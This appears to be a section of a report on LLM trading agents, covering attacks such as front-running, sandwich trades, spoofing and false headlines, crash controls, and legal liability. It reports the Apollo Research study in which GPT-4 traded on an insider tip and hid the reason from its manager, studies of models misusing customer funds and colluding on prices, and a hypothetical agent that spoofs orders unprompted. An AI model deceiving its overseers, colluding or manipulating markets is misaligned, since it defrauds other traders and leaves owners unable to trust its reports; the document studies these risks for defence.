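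Strictly, front-running means trading ahead of a customer's order that the broker knows about. People also use the term for anyone who buys just before a predictable purchase. In the shoe manufacturer's order book, the cheapest 100 shares cost $5,002 and the next offer is at $50.10. If a rival expects the agent's order for 100 shares, he can buy those 100 first and re-offer them at $50.09. The agent, which buys at whatever price is available, then pays him $5,009.

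A gain of $7 is hardly worth the trouble, but it grows with the number of agents that place the same order. The agent's owner can prevent the gain with a limit order, which sets the highest price she will pay. But a limit order may go unfilled when the price has risen for a good reason.

Sandwich trades are a more aggressive version, common on blockchains. Transactions there often wait in a public queue, so an attacker can see the agent's order and doesn't have to predict it. The attacker buys just before the agent, lets the agent's purchase raise the price, and sells immediately afterwards. According to Wang and Saxena, front-running bots can make trades like this within a single block, the batch of transactions a blockchain confirms together.

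Suppose an agent spends its customer's $20,000 on a token through a pool, a program that holds two assets and sets the price from their quantities. This pool holds 10,000 tokens and $1 million, and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. Normally the agent would receive 196 tokens. If an attacker first spends $50,000 on the token, he gets 476 tokens and the agent receives only 178, or 9% fewer. The attacker then sells his 476 tokens back for about $51,900, a profit of almost $1,900 before fees.

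The usual defence is a minimum on the number of tokens the agent will accept. With a minimum of 194, the pool would have rejected the agent's purchase. But if the language model chooses this minimum itself, it may set it too low, or text it reads may persuade it to.

In spoofing, a trader places large orders that he intends to cancel, so that others see more supply or demand than exists. An LLM agent that never sees the order book is hard to fool this way. In Wang and Saxena's headline tests, the prompts gave the models recent prices but no order book, so a false order could affect a decision only if other traders reacted and moved the price. TradingAgents takes more than four minutes to decide, and a spoofer may have cancelled his orders by then. An agent that checks the live order book at the same second every day is easier to fool, because the false orders need to be there only for that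 second.

Agents can also make their own orders harder to exploit by splitting them. In the simulated headline crash, 200 agents caused a flash crash in 87–93% of runs when they sold all at once, but in none when each agent split its sale into four orders. Wang and Saxena found that with 400 agents, every run crashed even with split orders. Splitting therefore helps when the group is small, but an owner cannot know how many other agents are about to sell.

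### TraderBench and manipulated prices

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TraderBench*, tested how agents trade when someone has tampered with the prices they read. They took historical cryptocurrency prices and made three altered versions:

- a noisy version with random price errors of about 2% and occasional jumps in volume to three times the normal level
- a "meta" version that combines noise with altered trends and false breakouts, in which the price seems to escape its usual range
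- an adversarial version with false signals aimed at common trading rules, such as buying when a short-term average rises above a long-term one

The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines total return, return relative to risk, the share of winning trades and the largest fall in the account's value. No language model judges the answers. The preprint's abstract mentions 13 models, but its tables list 12.

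| Model | Original prices | Noisy | Meta | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Seven others | 32.7–33.3 | 32.0–33.9 | 33.0–33.5 | 32.1–34.3 |

The other seven are Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7-Flash, two GPT-OSS models and three Qwen3 models. Their scores barely changed, and Yuan and colleagues infer from this that the agents followed a fixed strategy, probably buying and holding or hardly trading at all. If so, these agents resisted manipulation only because they ignored the market, and an owner could mistake that for skill.

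The table doesn't support Yuan and colleagues' claim that Gemma is the most exploitable model under adversarial conditions. Random noise hurt Gemma most, and Gemma still scored higher than any other model under the adversarial version. Four of the five models in the upper group did slightly or clearly better with the false signals than with the original prices. The benchmark has only six cryptocurrency tasks, and each model ran once, so some of these differences may be chance. The models are also older than GPT-6 Sol, the current default in TradingAgents.

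TraderBench has no opponent who earns money when the agent loses. It simulates manipulation by editing a file of past prices, so nobody spends money to create a false signal or adjusts the signal after seeing how the agent responds. The results are evidence about how agents read misleading charts, but they cannot show how much money a real manipulator would take from those agents.

The benchmark's options tasks suggest that an agent can lose money to another trader without being manipulated. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. The models scored 80 to 93 on calculating the profit or loss from an options trade, but only 18 to 53 on the "Greeks", which measure how an option's value responds to changes such as a move in the share price. An agent that gets the Greeks wrong may wrongly conclude that it has protected its owner against a fall in price. A trader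 who calculates them correctly can sell the agent the wrong protection at a price that looks fair.

*When Hallucination Costs Millions* (2025) comes closer to real deception. Its benchmark, CAIA, uses cryptocurrency markets, where agents must distinguish truth from manipulation. These markets are a hard test partly because gaps in regulation allow tactics that would be illegal in traditional markets. For the same reason, a poor result on CAIA may overstate the danger to an agent that trades only shares in large listed companies.

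### Agents that break the rules for profit

The agent itself can also cheat. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 act as a stock trader at an invented firm. They told it that the firm was struggling and needed better results, and that management disapproved of insider trading. A colleague then gave it a secret tip about a coming merger. GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of runs, and it usually hid the real reason for the trade when it reported to its manager.

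The experiment showed that a model could break a known rule for profit and conceal the violation without being asked to do either. It did not measure how often this happens in practice. The scenario deliberately put the model under pressure, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

Later work suggests the result was not limited to GPT-4. Apollo researchers reused the scenario to test lie detectors on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which also concealed insider trades. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti and colleagues asked nine models to play the head of a financial company who could misuse customers' money to pay the company's debts. The models differed widely in their willingness to do so, so a broker cannot assume that a new model will behave like the last one. Retail agents seldom receive secret merger news, so insider trading is a more realistic concern for agents inside banks and investment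 firms.

### Collusion without an agreement

Several agents can also profit together at everyone else's expense. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji) simulates traders that use Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation and updates it after every trade. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) summarises this work and a follow-up.

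In the simulation, a few programs receive information about an asset's value. If each trades aggressively on it, the price quickly reflects the information and their profits shrink. They would earn more if they all held back, but each has an incentive to trade a little more than the others. The programs often learned to hold back anyway, without communicating.

The programs colluded for different reasons depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, they learned that aggressive trading pushed the price past a threshold, after which the others also traded aggressively and everyone earned less. When there was a lot, they learned from a few unlucky losses to avoid aggressive trading altogether, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". Between the two extremes, collusion mostly disappeared. Where it occurred, prices contained less information and other traders found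 it harder to buy and sell without moving prices.

The follow-up gave the programs some ability to plan ahead. After good news, they jointly pushed the price above the asset's value and then sold to trend-following traders, who lost what the programs gained. An LLM agent told to follow trends, like the one in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, could lose money to such a scheme even if no other LLM agent took part.

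Goldstein considers the results credible for real markets because algorithms, unlike people in a laboratory, do not know that they are in an experiment. That is a fair point, but the simulated market may still differ from a real one, where rivals can enter, change their programs, or notice the pattern and trade against it. The results are also weak direct evidence about LLM agents. A Q-learning program develops its strategy through many rounds of trading, whereas an LLM agent starts with whatever its training and prompt provide, and may well recognise an experiment.

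Language models have behaved similarly when setting prices for goods. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The agents soon charged more than competition would normally allow, although nobody had told them to collude, so LLMs do not need Q-learning's long training to reach this outcome. Small changes in the wording of their prompts affected how much more they charged. But collusion is easier in a simulated market with only a few sellers. In a heavily traded stock, thousands of others can offer a better price, so LLM agents could probably collude more easily in a thinly traded one.

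*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* reports a related result for online shopping, where sellers know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. LLM sellers exploited weak reputation rules without being told to, and stricter enforcement reduced their deception. The setting is very different from a stock exchange, but the finding is some evidence that market rules can change how LLM agents behave, even when the model stays the same.

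## Limits and halts outside the model

Market crashes are rare, but Wang and Saxena argue that an attacker can cause one. If so, an agent that handles crashes badly has a security problem as well as a reliability problem, because the attacker can choose when the crash happens.

Limits and halts are more dependable when they run outside the model, in separate software that checks prices and orders and takes no news as input. A reliability engineer might accept a fault that appears once in ten years, but a security analyst has to assume that prices will fall at the worst moment for the agent, perhaps before the market opens, when few people are trading. The model is a poor safeguard then, since it may still be generating its last answer, or its output may already reflect a false news report.

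### A control for each phase of a crisis

The FARSIGHT framework divides a crisis into foresight, reaction, containment and recovery. For foresight, Wang and Saxena recommend software that tracks market figures and raises an alarm without input from the model. The figures include the VIX, the usual link between share prices and corporate credit, and the gap between a fund's price and the value of the shares it holds. After an alarm, the software might halve the agent's maximum order size. Such alarms offer little protection against a hoax, because in the simulated headline crash there was nothing unusual to measure until the agents began to sell.

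To respond to sudden market moves, Wang and Saxena propose a fast path, a set of rules that halts the agent without waiting for the model. Possible triggers are an unusually large fall within a minute, a sudden widening of the gap between bid and ask, or a jump in volatility. The software then freezes new orders and cancels nonessential pending ones. Trading should resume only when the market is clearly calmer than the threshold for a halt. Otherwise, conditions hovering near the threshold would keep switching the agent on and off.

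Containment means capping positions and losses. For the customer with $20,000, the instruction about a quarter of the account becomes code that rejects any order taking a holding above $5,000. Wang and Saxena give a stricter example, in which no new position may exceed 2% of the portfolio. That would be $400 for this customer, or eight shares of the shoe manufacturer. They also recommend loss limits per stock, per sector and per day, calculated from the broker's prices so that false text cannot change the figures.

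For options, the software has to calculate the largest possible loss on the whole position before it sends an order. Suppose an agent sells a put option that can oblige the agent's owner to buy 100 shares at $100 each. It also buys a put that lets her sell 100 shares at $95 each. She receives $100 for the pair and can lose at most $400. If a misleading text persuades the agent to leave out the second put, she can lose up to $9,900, and a cap on the order's size would not catch the omission.

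Recovery starts while the agent is still frozen. Wang and Saxena recommend saving a copy of its memory, replaying the day with clean data to find the inputs that misled it, and restarting with less leverage and stricter confirmation. After the false report of an arrest at the shoe manufacturer, the owner could rerun the day's decisions without that report. If the agent doesn't sell this time, the report was probably the cause, and she can delete any notes based on it.

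### What the published designs contain

The table breaks down Wang and Saxena's ratings of the 15 designs by phase and describes one of the better attempts at each phase. No design received full credit for any phase.

| Phase | Partial credit | No credit | Example of a partial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 5 | 10 | QuantAgent has a risk-monitoring agent, but its paper gives no specific measurements |
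| Reaction | 3 | 12 | The risk team in TradingAgents can overrule a trade, but only through messages between models |
| Containment | 6 | 9 | TradingGroup lets users set stop-loss levels, but does not enforce them fully automatically |
| Recovery | 7 | 8 | ContestTrade favours the agents that performed best, which does not help if they all fail together |

For full credit on reaction, a design needs only a halt that works without waiting for the model. None of the 15 papers describes such a halt.

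The audit of released code also found that none of the seven releases enforces a stop-loss, a position limit or a drawdown limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the model writes a stop-loss level into its report, but no code acts on it. FinAgent includes a trading strategy with a stop-loss, but the main program never calls that strategy. FinMem's developers commented out the instructions for a more cautious mode, so those instructions have no effect.

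These releases cannot send orders, so anyone who wants to trade with them has to add that code and could put limits in it. The broker may also apply its own limits. The audit therefore describes the research code a developer starts from, and a finished product may have limits that this code lacks. A developer who sees a "risk manager" in the design may wrongly assume that the limits already exist.

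Wang and Saxena conclude that the designs fall below the standard already required of trading algorithms without language models. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the American rule they cite applies to brokers, and a research paper on an ordinary trading algorithm might leave out the same controls. But controls are also missing outside research code. Wang and Saxena cite a 2026 survey of 230 banking professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer, in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. The survey covered AI models in general.

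### Rules for ordinary algorithmic trading

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, also called the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. According to the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must reject:

- orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital threshold
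- orders with an inappropriate price or size, judged individually or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates
- orders for securities that the customer may not trade

The broker must keep these controls under its own "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions (Federal Register, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). It therefore cannot leave them to a customer's LLM agent. *Market Access Rule*, by FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, lists shares, options, exchange-traded funds and debt among the products covered. The rule does not cover cryptocurrencies that are not securities. FINRA also reports finding firms without reasonable order limits or capital thresholds, so the rule does not guarantee that the controls exist.

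The EU's RTS 6 sets similar requirements for investment firms that use algorithmic trading. Wang and Saxena report that these firms must check orders before they enter the market and have a "kill functionality" that can cancel any or all unexecuted orders. A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades, so it has to act early.

Limit Up-Limit Down, a system on American exchanges, responds to prices rather than to anyone's orders. For large stocks, it keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. The pause applies to all buyers and sellers, whereas a broker's controls stop only the orders that pass through that broker.

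### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

These rules guard against failures like the software fault at Knight Capital, a large American broker, on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC's settlement with Knight, describes the fault. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight's software split each customer order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had filled the original. A function that Knight had not used since 2003 remained on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter used to stop this function, without retesting the function. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on the old function. When customer orders reached the eighth server with that setting, the old function started and kept sending orders without counting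 the shares it had already traded.

In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, it would have lost about $41 million in the four minutes that TradingAgents takes to reach one decision.

Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account that received the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to any software that could block trading. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and short sales together, more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen that did not display position limits. Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

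Other traders were affected too. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

Wang and Saxena compare Knight's unused code with the inactive parts of ContestTrade and FinMem. The comparison only partly works, because Knight's old code began running when it should not have, whereas FinMem's cautious mode is a safeguard that never runs. Knight's lack of an automatic block is a closer parallel, since neither the limit on Knight's account nor a position limit in an agent's prompt can stop an order.

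### When every order is within bounds

Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would probably have let them through. The firm needed a running total that blocked further orders, or a check that compared the orders leaving its software with the orders that had entered it. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to set aggregate limits as well as limits on each order. These limits can stop an agent that tries to buy 10,000 shares instead of 100, or that repeatedly sends the same order.

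A running total is less useful when the orders come from different customers. Suppose 400 agents each sell 300 shares of a $100 stock within four minutes of a false headline. Each order is worth $30,000, is at the market price, and is for fully paid shares that the customer already owns. No customer exceeds a credit threshold, because the sale brings in cash. The broker's own exposure, which the rule's financial controls aim to limit, barely changes either. Every order can therefore pass, although together the agents sell $12 million of one stock.

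The rule also lets brokers set narrower limits for a particular security where appropriate, so a broker could cap how much of a stock its customers' agents may sell in total within a few minutes. The broker would then have to decide whose orders to refuse, and it could not see agents at other brokers that might be selling the same stock.

### The controls in a simulated market

Wang and Saxena tested three controls with 400 agents in their simulated market. The fast path freezes new orders for ten minutes when the price falls by more than three standard deviations within a minute. The standard deviation measures the typical size of price changes, here during calm trading. Judging by the simulation's noise settings, this threshold is roughly 20 cents.

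The hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it loses 3% of a full position, or about $900. The third control is a source corroboration check, which the false headline always fails. Wang and Saxena did not test foresight or recovery.

The table shows the average deepest fall when the agents use DeepSeek's decisions, which did the most damage without controls.

| Controls | False headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
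|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast path | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast path and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

With the fast path on, Luna and Gemini gave the same figures as DeepSeek. The fast path works against all three shocks because the first sharp fall freezes the orders that other agents are about to send. It cannot reduce the outside crash below 9.2%, because the agents did not cause that part of the fall.

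Hard limits act too late to stop many of the sales that follow a false headline, because agents sell before they have lost anything. Even with these limits on, 6% of runs ended in a flash crash. Corroboration prevents those sales but has no effect when agents react to prices alone. When it missed 200 of 800 agents, those 200 acted on the headline and crashed the market in at least 80% of runs, even though the other 600 ignored it. With the fast path and hard limits also on, the market did not crash in any run, even when corroboration missed half of the agents.

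A halt also reduces what an attacker can earn, which can make a hoax hardly worth attempting. The short seller in the earlier example spent about $11,100 to gain $60,000. If the fast path limits the fall to $1.10 a share, he can gain at most $13,200 on his 12,000 shares, for a profit of about $2,100. To gain that much, he would have to buy back every share at the lowest price. If he captures only half of the fall, he loses about $4,500.

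### Why a stop-loss sale made crashes worse

Wang and Saxena also tested a stop-loss that sold the agent's shares at the same 3% threshold instead of halting the agent. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half.

As a simplified example, suppose all 400 agents bought at $100, so their stop-losses all trigger at $97. They then sell 120,000 shares almost at once. In a calm market, each 100 shares sold lowers the simulated price by 4 cents, so these sales lower it by $48, to $49. The actual fall could be larger because price impact rises with volatility. If the trigger prices differ, each group's sales push the price down to the next group's trigger. An agent that has stopped trading sells nothing, so its loss does not trigger losses for other agents.

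The 50 runs without a collapse are probably those in which Luna's agents faced the sell program, where the price fell only 2.6% and did not reach the trigger. Even with the fast path on, the price collapsed in all 150 outside-crash runs because stop-loss sales bypassed it.

A stop-loss can still make sense for one investor in a heavily traded stock. In real markets, investors buy at different prices and choose different thresholds, so their sales would be more spread out. Wang and Saxena include stop-losses among their recommendations, but advise halting the agent when many agents trade the same stock. A broker can count the agents its own customers use, but the owner of one agent cannot tell how many others are trading the stock.

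### Why exchange pauses came too late

Wang and Saxena added Limit Up-Limit Down to the simulation and ran the false headline 300 times, with 200 or 400 agents and each of the three models. Trading never paused. The agents' sales were spread over about four minutes, so the average that sets the band fell along with the price.

For example, suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The average over the last five minutes is then $96.80, and the lower edge of the band is 5% below that, at $91.96. The price has fallen 8% without leaving a band meant to allow only 5%. In the simulation, the price fell 8.2% with 400 DeepSeek agents, and their owners lost 4.8% of their holdings.

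The pause did help in the outside crash, which was faster. Trading stopped twice per run, and the DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 12.9%, compared with 17.3% without the pause. The simulated market resembles a thinly traded stock, but the 5% band is meant for large stocks. Smaller stocks generally have wider bands, so a pause might be even less likely to start in a real market.

### Why faster models deepened the crash

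Using a faster model instead of a halt could make a crash worse. Four minutes is too long to wait during a crash, but in the earlier results, DeepSeek agents that decided every 60 seconds deepened the outside crash to 35.9%.

The price fell further because the agents sold the same shares in less time. If all 400 sell within 240 seconds, they add 500 shares a second to the crash program's own sales, and the price is estimated to fall about $15 before value traders' buying balances the selling. If they all sell within 60 seconds, they add 2,000 shares a second, and the estimated fall is $34. These estimates are close to the simulated results, although not every agent sells in the simulations.

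A faster model may help one owner sell before the others, but not if they all have one. With the fast path and hard limits, the fall returned to 9.2% even with the faster agents. Trading agents therefore need a fast halt rather than a fast model.

### False halts and blocked trades

The fast path sometimes stops agents when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average. It halted Gemini's agents 2.4 times, because they often buy after small falls and move the price more. At ten minutes each, these halts would stop Gemini's agents for about 24 minutes of each calm hour. Two agents selling within a few seconds of each other may be enough to trigger a halt.

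Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced the halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Together with the hard limits, this threshold still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

Both controls together also reduced the Gemini agents' trading in a calm hour from 9.8% of their holdings to 4.1%. The 300-share cap accounts for much of this reduction, because each agent started with 300 shares and could not buy more. When Wang and Saxena raised the cap to 600, trading returned to 9.8%, and prices under the hard limits fell by about the same amount as before. A cap should therefore leave room for normal purchases.

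False halts could be more common in real markets. If price changes followed a normal curve, a fall of more than three standard deviations would occur in each stock about once every 740 minutes, or every two trading days. Real prices jump more often than a normal curve predicts, so a broker would need to set each threshold from the stock's own history.

An attacker could also trigger a halt on purpose. In the simulated market, selling about 500 shares lowers the price by 20 cents and costs the seller only about $50 in price impact. This might stop every agent from trading the stock for ten minutes, while the attacker trades without their competition. A higher threshold makes the attack more expensive but lets the price fall further in a real crash before the agents stop.

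### Holding a falling stock

A halt can leave an investor holding shares whose price should fall. But in Wang and Saxena's test with true bad news, agents without controls oversold and left their owners worse off than investors who kept their shares. With the fast path and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the shares' new value of $92.

The test favours halting because the simulated value traders always know the true value. They can bring the price close to $92 within a minute or two, before most of the slow agents have sold, so an agent loses little by waiting. When real news spreads more slowly, the first sellers get the best prices, which gives owners a reason to switch off their halts, though this is harder if the broker controls them.

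A loss limit is riskier when a stock keeps falling for days. Suppose the customer buys 100 shares of the shoe manufacturer at $50 and her agent must stop trading after a 3% loss, at $48.50. If a report of fraud is true and the shares fall to $20 while she still holds them, she loses $3,000 instead of the $150 she would have lost by selling at $48.50. She can still sell the shares herself, but she has to know that the agent has stopped. If she has borrowed money, her broker may also sell the shares without waiting for her. The design therefore needs an immediate alert and a person who can take over.

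### Halts that remove buyers

If many agents stop at once, the market loses their purchases as well as their sales. This did no harm in the simulation. Gemini's agents bought after a price fall in up to 67% of cases when their positions were new, but on balance they still deepened the outside crash, so freezing them helped. The value traders also never ran out of money, so the market did not need the agents as buyers. In a real market where agents made most of the purchases during a fall, the same halt could deepen it.

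Cancelling waiting orders is a particular risk. If 400 agents each have an order to buy 100 shares just below the current price, cancelling them removes demand for 40,000 shares as the sellers arrive. The simulation has no order book, so it cannot show this effect. A halt could instead leave the buy orders in place, but if the bad news were true, better-informed traders would sell to the frozen agents at too high a price.

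### One simulator, designed by the same researchers

Wang and Saxena designed both the controls and the market they tested them in. They varied the market and the agents across 15 settings, and in every one the fast path and hard limits kept the fall within 1.1 percentage points of the fall without agents. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one choice of parameter values.

However, all 15 settings have a single stock and accurate prices that reach the controls immediately. The main results also assume that every agent has the controls. If only half of 400 agents had them, the other 200 could still sell on the false headline, and 200 sellers were usually enough to cause a flash crash. Halts that only careful owners install would protect the market much less than halts at every broker. Wang and Saxena suggest a more realistic test with ABIDES, an existing market simulator,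 adjusted to match the order book of one real stock.

The flash crash of 2010 offers some evidence from a real market. According to the joint report by American regulators, the exchange's software paused trading in E-mini futures for five seconds, after which the price stopped falling and began to recover. But this was one event, and the pause stopped every trader in that market, so it is weak evidence of what happens when only the LLM agents stop.

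## Legal responsibility and supervision

Halts protect a market only if enough brokers install them, and a broker has less reason to pay for them if its customers bear all the losses. Neither American nor EU law treats an LLM agent as a person that can owe damages or go to prison, so when an agent loses money or breaks a market rule, responsibility has to fall on the people and companies involved.

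| Party | Main responsibility today | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Bears the account's losses and must not manipulate the market | How much she must know about the agent's orders to be at fault |
| Agent developer | Must keep its contract, and has an adviser's duties if it sells investment advice | When a general-purpose agent counts as an adviser or broker |
| Model provider | Must keep its contract with the developer or customer | Whether securities law applies to it at all |
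| Broker | Must supervise its business, control orders and keep records | Whether these duties change when the customer brings the agent |
| Exchange | Must watch for abuse and run trading pauses | What to do about many agents that act alike without an agreement |

One company can have several of these roles. Robinhood is both the developer and the broker for the agent inside its own app, but an outside agent on Robinhood is developed by a different company.

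### An agent deceived by false news

In the earlier example, an agent sells its owner's 100 shares of the shoe manufacturer because of a false report of an arrest, and she loses $400 when the price recovers.

Her clearest claim is against whoever wrote the report. In the United States, Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibit deception in connection with buying or selling securities. An investor who sues under them must show that she relied on the false statement, but here only software read it. She may be able to get around this because American courts often presume that investors in an efficient market rely on the price, which the false report had lowered. That presumption is harder to use for thinly traded stocks, where hoaxes work best.

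The EU's Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) treats spreading false information as manipulation if the person knew, or should have known, that it was false. It leaves claims for damages to national law, so the owner's chances of compensation depend on the country. In either system, her claim is worth little if nobody can identify the author or the author cannot pay.

A claim against the broker is harder to make. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, an American broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade. The broker can argue that it recommended nothing because an outside agent chose the trade. This argument is weaker when the agent is the broker's own, because that agent may choose the stock as well as place the order.

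The agent's developer might count as an investment adviser and so owe the customer a legal duty of loyalty and care. American law defines an adviser as someone in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. Publishers of impersonal advice are exempt, but an agent that reads a customer's holdings before it trades is not giving impersonal advice. It is less clear whether the definition covers a company that sells a general-purpose assistant and never mentions investing.

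Product liability law offers the owner little help. American courts generally do not let the buyer of a faulty product recover purely financial losses in a negligence claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for injury, property damage and lost data. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. The owner therefore has to rely on her contract with the developer, and software contracts usually limit what the developer has to pay.

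### What the brokers' terms say about losses

Robinhood tells customers that they "assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents" and that it is not responsible for losses from an agent's decisions. Customers also assume the risk of how outside AI companies use their data. Under these terms, the owner bears the $400 loss from the false arrest report.

The disclosures have no separate clause for a hijacked agent. If a malicious router changes an order for 100 shares to 400, the sentence about the agent's decisions may not apply, because the agent did not decide to buy 400. The broader sentence about trades that agents execute probably does apply. It is less likely to cover trades that a thief makes directly with the agent's stolen login, because no AI agent executed them.

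Other platforms also leave the investment risk with the customer, according to Finder's review of five companies' disclosures. Public makes customers solely responsible for judging whether a strategy suits them and for checking the instructions before they activate an agent. Users of SoFi's Composer who depart from the strategy's logic do so at their own risk. Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, which would help show whether the agent misread it, but Robinhood's terms do not promise compensation for a misread instruction.

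Finder also explains why the usual investor insurance does not apply. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash, when a broker fails and customers' assets are missing. It does not cover losses from a bad trade at a solvent broker. Regulation E, the federal rule that limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker.

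Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or the SEC's rules under it, so a broker cannot, for example, use a disclaimer to escape its duty to control orders. The broker can still use its contract terms to argue that a particular loss resulted from the customer's own investment decision. Many such disputes go to private arbitration, where an award does not bind later arbitrators, so customers could win several cases without settling the law.

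### An agent whose orders manipulate the price

Suppose a customer owns 200 shares of a thinly traded company and tells her agent to sell them for the best price it can get. The agent finds that the price rises a few cents after a large buy order appears. It places buy orders just below the market price, sells a few shares as the price rises, and cancels the buy orders before anyone fills them. It repeats this for two weeks. The customer never suggested the tactic and has not read the logs. Robinhood gave agents separate tools to place and cancel share orders within months of launching the product, so an agent could do this without special access.

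This is spoofing, and liability for it under American law depends heavily on the trader's intent. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act prohibits a series of trades that moves a price or creates apparent activity, if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Under Rule 10b-5, the Supreme Court requires scienter, meaning an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and most federal appeals courts also accept extreme recklessness. In futures, which Webull lets agents trade, the law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order executes. On these facts, the customer had no such intent.

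The SEC could also use Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, parts of which cover conduct that operates as a fraud on buyers and require only negligence. The agent sold shares to people at an inflated price, and the SEC could argue that its owner was negligent because a careful owner would have checked what the agent was doing. It is unsettled how much checking the law requires of a retail customer.

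MAR puts much more weight on effects. An order that gives, or is likely to give, a false signal about supply, demand or price can be manipulation whatever the trader intended. The person who placed it has a defence if she shows a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice, but cancelling orders to raise a price is unlikely to meet either test. The regulation expressly includes algorithmic strategies. An EU regulator could therefore act against the customer without proving intent, although national law may require at least negligence for a fine.

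The EU directive on criminal sanctions for market abuse, however, requires member states to make manipulation a crime in serious cases when it is intentional. The difference between the two systems therefore mostly concerns civil and administrative penalties.

In both systems, the broker can notice the pattern more easily than the customer, because it sees every order and cancellation. EU firms that execute trades must detect and report suspicious orders. In the United States, the SEC sued the broker Lek Securities in 2017 for letting a foreign trading firm place manipulative orders through its systems, and Lek settled in 2019. The traders in that case were human, and the SEC said Lek knew about their tactics. A broker that merely failed to spot an agent's pattern would more likely be charged with poor supervision than with manipulation.

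### Whose intent counts

In cases of automated manipulation, courts have looked for intent in the program's design. Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, used software that placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second. Its programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys. A jury convicted Coscia in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the verdict.

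The same reasoning covers an owner who describes a manipulative tactic in the agent's prompt. It does not apply when the owner asks only for the best price and the language model generates the tactic, because no person designed the tactic into the agent.

The owner's later knowledge could supply the missing intent. If her broker warns her after three days and she leaves the agent running, a regulator has a much better case for recklessness. But this approach rewards owners for not reading their agents' logs, because an owner who reads them may become liable for what she finds and can no longer say she did not know. A duty to supervise would reverse that incentive by making it a fault not to look.

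A model's explanations of its trades are weaker evidence of intent than they seem. A log might contain the sentence "these bids will attract buyers", which looks like an admission of intent. A company can be liable based on its employees' intent, but it is unsettled whether a court would treat a model's text the same way. The text may also misstate how the model reached its decision. In Apollo Research's insider trading experiment, GPT-4 usually hid the real reason for its trade.

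Developers are harder to hold liable than their customers. Jitesh Thakkar's company wrote software for the London trader Navinder Sarao, and American prosecutors charged Thakkar with helping Sarao to spoof. In 2019 the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them. Thakkar had built a custom feature for one trader, and a company that sells a general model to millions of people knows far less than he did about how each of them will use it.

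Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* makes the user responsible for manipulative order patterns "regardless of whether you intended it". This version was for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, and the terms for customers may differ. The responsibility clause can determine whether Robinhood or the user pays, but a prosecutor would still have to prove intent. Under the agreement, pausing the agent does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received, so a user who discovers the pattern has to cancel them separately.

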